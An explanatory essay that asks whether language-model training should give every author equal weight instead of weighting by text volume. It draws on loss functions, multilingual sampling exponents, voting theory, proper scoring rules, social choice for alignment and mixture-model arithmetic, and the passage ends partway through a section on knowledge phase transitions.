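# Should Every Author Count Equally in a Language Model's Training Text?

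## How text volume becomes weight in language-model training

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a corpus, a very large collection of writing that usually includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Some people wrote much more of the corpus than others, and under the usual training procedure, someone with a million words in it has ten thousand times the weight of someone with a hundred. This can look unfair, which suggests giving every author the same weight, however much they wrote. Whether that makes sense depends on what the weight is and which part of the training procedure produces it.

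### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the network takes the tokens so far, the context, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that the author actually wrote. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training loss is the average penalty over all N tokens in the corpus:

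L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | tokens before it)

The training algorithm, gradient descent, changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each of which should lower L.

Lowering this average moves the model's predictions towards the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose a phrase occurs ten times, followed by "coffee" seven times and "tea" three times. A model that gives "coffee" probability q and "tea" probability 1 − q has an average loss of −(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, which is the frequency of "coffee" after this phrase in the corpus. The same holds for any context. As Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, the best prediction for a network that could represent any function is the number of times a token follows the context divided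 by the number of times the context occurs.

Real networks only approximate this. Izzo tested Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus, on a sample of contexts spread evenly over different lengths and frequencies. For 20% of the sample, predictions matched corpus frequencies almost perfectly. Many of the worst mismatches were on contexts that occur once or twice. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the corpus, so its single continuation has a frequency of 100%. The largest model gave that continuation almost no probability because many others were plausible, which is generalisation and hardly a fault. The results were more surprising for contexts that occur more than ten thousand times with many different continuations. The more varied the continuations, the worse the largest model matched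 their frequencies, although longer contexts helped. Questions on which authors disagree also have varied continuations, but Izzo's listed examples in this group are mostly code and markup, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to opinions.

Word frequencies in the training corpus still have a measurable effect on the model. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different web corpora using the same recipe. In all eight comparisons with their largest model, accuracy on a benchmark was higher when the corpus's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. The corpora also differed in genre and curation, which could have produced the same ordering. So they filtered documents within a single corpus, held training at 70 billion tokens, and found that accuracy on the target tasks rose by about 14 percentage points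 for each bit of reduction in the frequency mismatch. Changing which text is used for training therefore changes the model, even though no author has a fixed share of its output.

### From tokens to authors

Authors do not appear in the formula for the loss. They appear as soon as one groups its terms by who wrote them. Let author a have nₐ tokens in the corpus, and let Lₐ be the average loss on that author's text. Then

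L = Σ (nₐ/N) · Lₐ

where the sum runs over all authors. Author a's weight is nₐ/N, their fraction of the corpus. This is volume weighting, and it follows from counting every token once. (Developers already depart from it when they filter pages or remove duplicates.)

Equal author weighting multiplies the loss on each token of author a by 1/nₐ. Each author's tokens then add up to a total weight of one, and with A authors the loss becomes

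L = (1/A) Σ Lₐ

Between these two rules lies a whole family, with an exponent α that sets how strongly volume counts:

share of author a = nₐ^α / Σ n^α

At α = 1 the formula gives volume weighting, and at α = 0 it gives equal author weighting. Values in between shrink the advantage of prolific authors without removing it. In a corpus with two authors, one with 10,000 tokens and one with 100, the ratio of their weights is 100^α. The other columns below are calculated from this ratio.

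| α | Weight of long author to short author | Short author's share | Times training repeats the short author's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 25 to 1 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 |

The last column assumes that the developer trains on 10,100 tokens, the size of the corpus, and draws some text more often to reach the desired shares. At α = 0, the network trains on the short author's hundred tokens about fifty times and on only half of the long author's text.

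One way to apply such a rule is to draw text more often. The other is to draw text as before and multiply the loss on it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent when each training step uses the entire corpus. The required multiplier is the new sampling probability divided by the old one. For the author with less text in the example above, raising that probability from 1% to 50% requires a multiplier of about 50.

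In practice, developers compute each training step on a small random batch rather than the entire corpus, so the two methods behave differently. Multiplying the loss on rare text by 50 produces an occasional very large step, while resampling produces frequent steps of ordinary size. Li and colleagues trained models to translate English into two languages, Romanian, with 600,000 examples, and a larger language with tens of millions. When the larger language was Czech, the variance in step size was 2.25 under loss weights and 0.62 under resampling. Resampling also learned faster, but in the experiments with French, its stronger settings made the model fit the repeated Romanian examples so closely that its predictions on new Romanian text got worse, a problem called overfitting. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out text. Weighting an author's text in the loss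 and changing how often training draws it are therefore two ways to optimize the same objective, though training proceeds differently under each.

### The precedent of multilingual models

Developers of multilingual models faced the same problem some years ago, with languages instead of authors. Li and colleagues count 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili in one well-known web corpus. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) trained Google's model of that name on 101 languages from this corpus, and sampled each language with probability proportional to its number of examples raised to the power α. They called choosing the sampling rates "a zero-sum game", because the model may overfit a small language if it is sampled too often and will learn a large one badly if it is sampled too rarely. They settled on α = 0.3. Li and colleagues give the resulting rates as 5.67%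 for English and 0.5% for Swahili, which reduced the ratio between them from 2,733 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

Xue and colleagues chose the exponent, α, that gave the best test performance across languages. On a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, raising α to 0.7 increased accuracy in Russian from 81.5% to 82.8% but reduced it in Swahili from 75.4% to 70.6%. Lowering α to 0.2 helped Urdu slightly and hurt most other languages. In both cases, the average across languages fell from 81.1% to 80.7%. The formula flattens differences in the amount of text in each language and doesn't account for how many people speak it.

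Sampling in proportion to volume is still a common default, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The survey also describes the exponent as widespread in multilingual work, where it is usually expressed as a temperature, T = 1/α. Most of the models it lists have a T of 1.43 or 3.33, equivalent to an α of 0.7 or 0.3. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses an α of 0.3 for mixtures of up to 200 languages. Others even out the languages' shares much less. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) uses a temperature of 1.21 for a set of Southeast Asian languages plus English, which lowers English from 94.3% of the text to 89.7%, the same share as in Llama 2, an earlier model.

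Complete equality is rarer because it means repeating small datasets many times. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), on speech recognition for Chinese dialects, rejects equal sampling because it draws extremely small datasets too often. A method from *UniMax* (2023) comes as close to equality as a fixed limit on repeats allows. Starting with the smallest language, it gives each language an equal share of the training budget, or less if an equal share would require more than a set number of passes over the same text. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) applies a version with a limit of six passes. Swedish and Persian get one pass each, Estonian 4.5, and most of the smaller languages all six. In a comparison in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), however, the capped method led to worse text prediction in all seven languages than plain temperature sampling at 3.33.

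Equalizing authors is harder than equalizing languages because some authors have so little text. Swahili, a small language in mT5's training corpus, still has a billion tokens, while an author may have only a hundred. Six passes over a hundred tokens is only six hundred tokens, far fewer than a novel contains. To weight all authors equally, a developer must repeat the text of authors who wrote little far beyond the usual limits, multiply the loss on that text by very large factors, or discard most of what prolific authors wrote.

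McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained a small language model with equal weight per author by discarding text. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, they wanted a model for phone keyboards from which nobody could work out whether a particular person's writing had been in the training data. Because "one user may contribute many thousands of examples", protecting single examples was not enough, and they had to limit each user's total effect. Their general formula weights each user in proportion to their volume of text, up to a cap. For the experiments, they took Reddit posts, removed every user with fewer than 1,600 tokens and cut the rest to exactly 1,600 each. This gave the remaining 763,430 users equal weight, but would have given none to the hundred-token author in the table above.

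McMahan and colleagues equalised users to protect privacy. Later work such as *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) has the same purpose, and gives each user the same privacy guarantee regardless of how many records they contributed. McMahan and colleagues also compared their private model with a non-private one trained on the same equalised users. They had no version weighted by volume, so the experiment shows that equal weighting can work on a small scale, but not how it affects a model's predictions.

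### The stages of training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage, which produces a base model that continues text but is not yet an assistant. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the later stages for an openly released family of models. The largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Mid-training then continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, with long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.) Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers to prompts. Preference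 optimisation moves it towards answers that raters prefer, or that a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers scores highly. For its largest model, the K2 Team relied on automatic checks of whether a task had succeeded, followed by supervised fine-tuning.

The pretraining data in that recipe include about 10 trillion machine-generated tokens, which have no human author in the ordinary sense. The team chose its mix of sources by predicted benchmark scores, much as the developers of mT5 chose their exponent. Neither team based its weights on a judgement about how much any person's views should count.

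Voting does have a technical place in post-training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when people differ in ways the data do not record, a standard loss for learning from their comparisons combines their preferences according to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. Those raters state which answers they prefer, whereas authors in a pretraining corpus have not ranked anything, and nₐ/N sets how often training draws on an author's text. That weight could still act like a vote if a larger share of the text gave an author more influence over the positions the finished model takes. The case for equal author weighting therefore depends on whether an author's weight is a vote, a sampling rate, or both.

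## Is writing text like casting a vote?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, thinks that it is. Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from 2024, tells his host: "By writing, you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth". (The Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a nickname for language models.) On his account tokens are the currency of this vote, and people who do not write give up their part in the future. Some writers already tailor their work for AI, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. Branwen means this as a reason to write more and does not complain about unequal shares. But if writing is voting, prolific authors vote far more often than others, and the complaint is easy to construct:

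1. A text records what its author endorses.
2. Training combines all the texts into one verdict.
3. The verdict affects many people, who have equal claims on it.
4. A verdict of that kind should count each person equally.

So training should give every author the same weight, however much they wrote. All four premises are plausible for an ordinary election. Whether they hold for a training corpus depends partly on why elections count people equally.

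### Why votes are equal

Most political philosophers think each adult should have one vote, equal in weight to everyone else's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting*. They disagree about why, and several of the reasons apply only where a group has to make a binding decision. The encyclopedia's *Democracy* entry defines democracy as a way of making decisions that bind all members of a group, with some kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage.

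Peter Singer argues that when people have to share one set of arrangements but disagree about what it should be, anyone who insists on their own plan is in effect claiming to be dictator over the others. An equal say is a fair compromise because everyone gives up that claim. Jeremy Waldron argues along similar lines. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes him as saying that majority decision gives each person's view equal weight in "the process by which one view is selected as the group's". Waldron sees this as a way to respect people as well as to get them to act together. Both arguments apply only when one view has to prevail, since nobody would have to compromise if everyone could go their own way. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (2020) argues that in Waldron's theory the need for collective action is more fundamental than the disagreement. If that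 is right, disagreement within a corpus does not call for a vote until a group has to act on the corpus together.

Thomas Christiano adds that equal treatment must be visible. People's interests matter equally, but everyone has a biased and fallible understanding of those interests, including their own. People also have a strong interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. When they disagree about how to shape a society they share, an equal say is the only form of equal treatment that everybody can recognise. Niko Kolodny argues that political decisions direct the state's power to coerce, and that someone with more control over that power has a higher social status than the rest. David Estlund argues that people should obey democratic decisions because democracy does better than a coin toss and is the most reliable of the systems that all reasonable citizens could accept.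 Kolodny's and Estlund's arguments plainly assume a decision that somebody will enforce or that others have a duty to obey.

Another common argument is that governments look after people who can vote. After African Americans regained the vote in the United States in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state. Governments respond to voters because politicians want to stay in office, but authors cannot vote a language model out.

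Two other reasons depend less on a binding decision. Carol Gould argues from liberty: the social, legal and cultural environment shapes everyone's life, so everyone should have equal control over it. Much of a culture forms without any formal decision. The second reason is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely and judges independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem applies to any question with a correct answer, whether or not the decision is binding. Its assumptions are hard to meet on the web, where people copy each other and write plenty of things they don't believe. It also supports equal weights only as a means to accuracy, so it would no longer support them if some voters were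 known to be more reliable.

Theorists dispute the step from equal claims to equal votes. Li (2022) defends it, concluding against many of them that equal moral standing is an important ground for equal votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would weight votes by how much each person has at stake, since otherwise the minor interests of many can repeatedly outvote the deep interests of a few. Equal standing would then require unequal votes, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and interest groups would try to influence the measurement. Even if Li is right, the conclusion concerns voting systems, so a defender of equal author weighting still has to show that training is one.

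Treating text as a vote is harder to justify than it looks, because democracies give people equal votes but not equal influence on public debate. Ronald Dworkin observed that public deliberation inevitably gives more influence to people who argue well and are more willing to take part. Jürgen Habermas distinguishes the formal bodies that deliberate and decide, such as legislatures and courts, from an informal public sphere that he calls "wild" because nobody coordinates it. Much of a web corpus comes from the informal side. A newspaper columnist has more influence on public opinion than her neighbour, though each has one vote. If writing is speech, then democracies already tolerate some people producing more of it than others. The voting argument therefore holds only if training a model on that speech makes it count as votes.

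### What an author endorses

An election's rules give a ballot a fixed meaning. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting, argue that someone who votes for the Ku Klux Klan thereby identifies with its racist policies, however small its chance of winning. A historian who reprints a Klan leaflet to explain how the Klan recruited does not identify with those policies, but the leaflet's words still enter the corpus as part of her share. Equal author weighting changes how often the model trains on the propaganda she quotes, but it doesn't turn that propaganda into her opinion.

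A novelist who writes a long, persuasive speech for a murderer may agree with none of it. It is unclear who the author of a court transcript is. The stenographer typed it, but the words came from witnesses, lawyers and a judge, many of whom contradict each other. If the stenographer counts as the author, a whole career of transcripts becomes the vote of one person who expressed no view. If the speakers count as the authors, a witness who lied under oath has voted for the lie. An advertisement endorses buying the product, but the copywriter may never have used it, and the company that paid for the text may not believe the claims.

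Insincerity alone does not disqualify a vote. When people vote strategically for someone else because their favourite has no chance, officials still count their ballots. But a strategic ballot names an option, which the murderer's speech doesn't do until somebody decides which question it answers and on which side. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that any collective choice about an AI system must first specify its alternatives. They consider treating every possible setting of a network's parameters as an alternative, but dismiss the idea as conceptually intractable, and novelists certainly weren't choosing among parameter settings when they wrote.

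Text can also affect a model in ways that its subject or author would not have chosen. Branwen's example is the journalist Kevin Roose, who had a notorious exchange with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot. According to Branwen, later models treat Roose badly because of it. If so, Roose had far more influence on those models than most people do, but he almost certainly didn't want the result.

The premise does fit some texts, such as signed opinion pieces, petitions, product reviews and letters to the editor, which usually state what their authors think. A defender could restrict the argument to these, but then the rule would no longer give every author in a corpus equal weight. Someone would have to identify the passages in which people speak for themselves, work out what they are claiming, and count each person once on each question. That is closer to running an opinion survey than to changing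 nₐ/N. The restricted argument also wouldn't justify reweighting novels, manuals or computer code.

### Predictions and verdicts

Suppose one prompt opens a letter by a lifelong opponent of capital punishment and another opens a letter by a supporter. A good model continues each letter with the arguments such a person would give, and it can be right both times. A parliament, by contrast, has to either keep the penalty or abolish it. Training does not require the model to reconcile the two letters, because the loss on each depends only on how well the model predicted that letter from its opening. If supporters have written ten times as much, the model gets more practice at predicting their arguments and may get better at it, but it should still continue the opponent's letter with arguments against the penalty.

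Predicting, endorsing and deciding are different activities. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is predicting, a farmer who hopes for rain is endorsing it, and a council that calls off the village fair is deciding. Statisticians judge the forecaster with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

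Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose that the rule pays forecasters whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of q earns on average

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The rule rewards the forecaster for claiming certainty. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is instead a penalty, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Its average is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This comes to 0.21 at q = 0.7 and to 0.25 at both 0.5 and 0.9, so honesty pays.

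The loss in language-model training, −log p, is strictly proper as well. Let p now stand for the true probabilities of the possible next tokens and q for the model's. The expected loss is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The model cannot change the first term on the right. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. This is why the best prediction for "coffee" in the earlier example was its frequency, 70%, regardless of whether coffee drinkers deserve that share. Similarly, a pollster who expects a small party to get 3% of the vote but publishes 10% out of fairness makes a worse forecast without raising the party's share of the vote.

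A proper scoring rule identifies the best forecast only once the target distribution p is fixed, and the weighting rule helps determine p. Under volume weighting, p describes what comes next at a position drawn at random from the whole corpus. Under equal author weighting, it describes what comes next when one first draws an author at random and then a position in that author's text. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper for both, so a model minimizes its expected loss by matching whichever distribution is the target. The loss therefore can't establish which distribution a developer should want, or that equal author weighting makes a predictor worse.

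A defender of equal weights can fairly reply that weighting authors by volume is also a choice and needs its own defence. Counting each token once trains a model to predict what comes next in a random piece of the corpus, which users rarely want to know. The defences of volume weighting are practical, mainly that it avoids repeating short texts many times. They don't show that prolific authors deserve a greater say, and they leave room for other weights where the task calls for them. For example, a phone keyboard serves people who each type their own messages, so sampling a person first and then some of their text may fit its job better than sampling tokens directly. That would be an argument about prediction rather than votes.

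### The default answer as a verdict

The best way to repair the voting argument is to drop the claim that training itself produces a verdict and consider instead what people get from the finished system. When someone asks an assistant whether capital punishment is wrong, without indicating whose view they want, the model gives its default answer. Ten million people who ask may get much the same answer. On this view, it hardly matters that the developer trained the model to predict text. Similarly, if a regulation closes schools at 35 degrees, a thermometer's reading determines whether they close, even though nobody built the thermometer for that purpose.

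How closely an author's weight resembles a vote depends on how the developer draws answers from the model. Suppose that, with no cue in the prompt, the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%. If the system samples at those rates, nearly half of users will get "no". This resembles what voting theorists call a random ballot, in which one ballot drawn by lot decides the result. If the system always gives the more probable answer, every user gets "yes", even though its lead is only two percentage points. A small change in authors' weights could then reverse the answer for every user, but the same change would have no effect if the probabilities were 80% and 20%.

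Gould's argument from liberty fits this case best. Default answers that reach millions of people are part of the cultural environment, and everyone has an interest in how that environment forms. But newspapers, schoolbooks and search engines are part of it too, and few people conclude that every author is entitled to the same number of readers. The defender can answer that no newspaper addresses as many people on as many subjects as a language model does, one at a time and in the same voice. This is a difference of degree, but a large one, and it is most of what makes the repair persuasive.

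The other reasons for equal votes apply less well to training text. Kolodny's depends on coercion, and users are free to ignore a chatbot. Christiano wants equality that people can see, and the sampling weights in a pretraining run are very hard to see. Singer's and Waldron's arguments apply only where one view has to prevail. A developer must choose some default behaviour, even if it is refusing to answer, but that behaviour need not involve taking a side. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a voting rule could pick several responses that together represent people's views, and that the system could then list them. They also note that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question.

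A larger problem is that the people affected by a default answer are not the people who wrote the corpus. The corpus can include a novelist who died in 1870 and has no stake in what a chatbot tells people today, while leaving out a user who has a stake but has never published anything. Philosophers call the question of who belongs to the voting public the boundary problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's voting entry reviews the main proposals. One is to include everyone whom the decision affects. Robert Goodin objects that who is affected may depend on the result. For example, if Britain votes on sending 5% of its national income to its former African colonies, the people there are affected only if the vote passes. Other proposals include everyone who is subject to a state's coercion, or all its adult citizens. All of these proposals have difficult cases, but none defines the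 public as the people who have text in a training corpus. The third premise is about the equal claims of the people who live with the answers, but the conclusion gives equal weight to the people who wrote the corpus.

### Where social choice theorists count people

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences or judgements into a collective one. Conitzer and colleagues, who include several voting theorists, wrote their paper after a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley on applying the theory to AI. They begin with the stakeholder population, the people whom a system will affect, and would ideally take all of their preferences into account. If that is impractical, they suggest using a representative sample, elected representatives, or a system that lets people delegate their say to others. They mainly propose to count these people through human feedback,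 the comparisons and ratings of answers that developers collect in post-training.

Conitzer and colleagues describe an ordinary procedure in which a single rater ranks the answers to each prompt. They would have a jury rank the same answers, combine the rankings by an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. They also propose training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then applying it to a representative set of characteristics and combining the predicted ratings. In their most radical version, the language model is only pretrained. It generates many candidate answers to each prompt, a second model simulates how a representative panel would judge them, and the system returns the winner. Prediction and decision are separate steps here. The simulated panel members need to be accurate, however much of the corpus people like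 them wrote, and equality depends on the composition of the panel and the voting rule.

Equal votes do not settle the outcome even then. The paper gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head contests, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A method called ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins. All three rules count every voter equally, but each produces a different winner. Giving authors equal weight would not produce a winner under any of these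 rules, because authors have not ranked anything.

Conitzer and colleagues also leave room for unequal votes. Voting rules are usually required to give the same result if two voters swap ballots. This requirement, which they call anonymity, rules out weighted voting. They suggest that AI developers might have reasons to depart from it, for example when some raters have more experience or when raters have influenced one another, and they leave open whether democratic norms apply here at all. They also discuss false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Equal author weighting lacks this property, because a writer who publishes under ten pseudonyms would get ten shares unless the developer could link them. Under volume weighting, using pseudonyms would not increase the writer's share, but writing more would.

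According to the paper's last paragraph, social choice could also help determine the data on which AI systems are trained. People would then vote on what goes into the corpus, which would extend collective choice to pretraining but would not make the texts themselves ballots.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also place the problem in feedback after pretraining. Developers have usually treated conflicting ratings as noisy measurements of a judgement that everyone shares. When raters really disagree, a single reward model does more than estimate, because it has to fix a trade-off between them. Pretraining still matters in their account. With an idealised form of the usual training method, the probability of answer y to prompt x ends up proportional to

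π_base(y | x) · exp(βr(y))

Here π_base is the model before this step, usually after some supervised fine-tuning, r(y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and β sets how strongly scores count. Suppose A and B are the only candidate answers, and the earlier model favours A by nine to one. If the two scores are equal, the odds stay the same. If B scores higher and β times the difference is 3, B's odds improve by a factor of about 20, and its probability rises from 10% to 69%. So an author's weight may affect the default answer through the first factor, while the raters' judgements affect it through the second.

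### Which outputs are like verdicts

The strength of the voting argument therefore depends on what the model is producing. When the context shows whose view the user wants, as with the two letters on capital punishment, the model isn't giving a verdict in which everyone could claim an equal share. People can still complain if the model portrays their side badly, but the remedy is to portray it more accurately.

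On factual questions, people's equal standing doesn't entitle them to an equal say in a model's default answer, even though that answer reaches many people. Counting people equally can't change the boiling point of water, and it is useful only so far as it leads to the right answer. The argument for equal weight is stronger on contested questions of value, where the default answer reaches many people with equal claims and a developer could reasonably want to give them an equal say. The argument also assumes that the people counted are endorsing an answer, as voters do. That is true of raters who compare answers and of people who are surveyed directly, but not of most of the text in the corpus.

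The case for political equality is strongest when an institution acts on a model's output. Conitzer and colleagues mention that the US federal government might adopt a single system that affects all its citizens. If officials used its answers to decide who receives a benefit, the decisions would be binding and the state would enforce them. All the reasons for political equality would then apply to the people subject to those decisions, whether or not they had written any of the training text.

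## What changes when each author counts equally

Weighting authors equally changes the resulting model, whether or not their texts are votes. The change is easiest to follow in an ideal model with unlimited capacity and unlimited text from every author. Real models have limited capacity and limited text, and most of the drawbacks of equal weighting appear only under those limits.

### Authors as a mixture

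Suppose that each document has one author and that all documents are the same length, so that an author's share of the documents is also their share of the tokens. Let pₐ(x) be the probability that author a, when writing a document, writes x, and let wₐ be the author's weight. A document drawn at random from the weighted corpus is then x with probability

p(x) = Σ wₐ pₐ(x)

Researchers who tune training mixtures apply the same formula to whole domains of text instead of authors, as in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026).

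Equal author weighting changes the weights but leaves every pₐ alone. A supporter of the death penalty writes the same letters however often the developer draws them. What changes is the prior, meaning the probability that each author is the one writing before the model has any text to go on. A context c then updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

wₐ(c) = wₐ pₐ(c) / Σ w_b p_b(c)

where the sum runs over all authors b. The best prediction for the next token is an average of the authors' own predictions under these updated weights. A network with the lowest possible loss makes the same predictions, though it need not store a list of authors anywhere.

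Suppose two groups have the same number of authors, but group A wrote 90% of the text and group B wrote 10%. On some yes-or-no question, A's members answer yes with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.2. If nothing in the context favours either group, a volume-weighted model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Counting each author equally gives each group half the weight, and the probability falls to 0.50.

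If the context contains something 50 times more likely to come from B than from A, perhaps a slogan that B's members like, the odds of A to B go from 9:1 to 9:50 under volume weighting, and from 1:1 to 1:50 under equal weighting.

| Context | "Yes" under volume weighting | "Yes" under equal weighting | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours neither group | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 50 times likelier under B | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
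| 50 times likelier under A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Equal weighting multiplies the odds of B against A by nine in every context. A cue nine times likelier under B has the same effect, so adding one to the prompt brings the volume-weighted model to the 0.50 that the equal-weighted model gives by default. A factor of nine is small, since a few sentences in someone's own voice can easily provide stronger evidence of which side they are on. With those sentences in the prompt, the two models give nearly the same probabilities. Equal weighting therefore matters most for default answers, where the voting argument was also strongest.

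Giving authors equal total weight doesn't give them equal weight on a particular question, because their weight after a prompt also depends on how much of their text resembles it. If two authors have equal total weight, but one devotes half her text to capital punishment and the other 1%, the odds after a prompt on capital punishment are about 50 to 1 that the first is writing. Equal weighting makes authors count on a subject in proportion to the fraction of their text that is about it, whereas volume weighting makes them count in proportion to how much they wrote about it. Under equal weighting, someone whose only contribution to the corpus is one angry comment on the subject keeps their full weight, while a historian who covered it in one of her hundred articles keeps a hundredth of hers. To count each person equally on each question, a developer would have to sort the text by question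 and reweight it separately for each.

### What it costs in prediction

An ideal model loses very little predictive accuracy from equal weighting. The penalties on a document's tokens add up to −log of the probability that the model gives to the whole document. The volume-weighted mixture gives document x the probability 0.9 p_A(x) + 0.1 p_B(x), and the equal-weighted one gives it 0.5 p_A(x) + 0.5 p_B(x). The first can exceed the second by a factor of at most 0.9/0.5, however the two groups write. The extra loss from equal weighting is therefore at most

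log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 nats

for the entire document (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Spread over a thousand tokens, that is 0.0006 nats per token. On B's documents equal weighting reduces the loss, by up to log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61 nats. Averaged over the corpus as it stands, with nine documents by A to each one by B, the extra loss is at most 0.37 nats per document.

With many authors, the bound on the extra loss per document is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any author's weight falls. If one of a million authors wrote 1% of the corpus, equal weighting cuts that author's weight by a factor of 10,000, so the extra loss is at most 9.2 nats per document. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.01 nats per token.

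So the default answer can move by 24 percentage points while the loss per token changes only in the fourth decimal place. The ideal case therefore doesn't support the objection that equal weighting must ruin a model's predictions. But a developer who watches only the loss could change a model's default answers on a contested question without noticing.

### Too little capacity

Once the context identifies the author, an ideal model predicts that author's text as well as possible, so how much each author counted in training no longer matters. A model that is too small can't do this, and how much each author counted then partly determines whose text it predicts badly.

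An extreme case is a model that can only give "yes" the same probability in every context, even after a signature that identifies the writer's group. Trained with volume weights, it learns a probability of 0.74. Compared with a model that predicts each group's true rate, its average excess loss is 0.01 nats per answer from A and 0.64 per answer from B. With equal weights, it learns 0.50, and the excess loss is 0.19 nats for both groups, which is much better for B but worse for A. Because A wrote most of the text, the average excess loss over the corpus rises from 0.07 to 0.19 nats.

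Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) derives the best weights for training such a model when the data come from a different population than the one it will be used on. With enough data, the best weight for an example is the frequency of its input in the target population divided by its frequency in the data. By that standard, equal author weighting is the right correction only if the model will be used on contexts that come equally from every author in the corpus.

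Weights of this kind can also make training unstable when data are scarce. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains that Shimodaira also proposed raising the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1, which introduces some bias but makes training more stable. Applied to authors, this gives the same family of compromises between volume and equal weighting, with α = 1 − λ.

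### Facts that fall below a threshold

In the toy model, the distribution of errors changes smoothly with the weights. A language model's factual knowledge can change much more abruptly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this in experiments on invented people, reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They gave each person a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and used varied templates to turn these facts into sentences. They then trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it completed the fact exactly.

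With 320,000 biographies and a model of 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the training text rose from 10% to 25%, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies and 410 million parameters, accuracy rose from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost none of the biographies after an extended run in which it trained on each one about 3,000 times.

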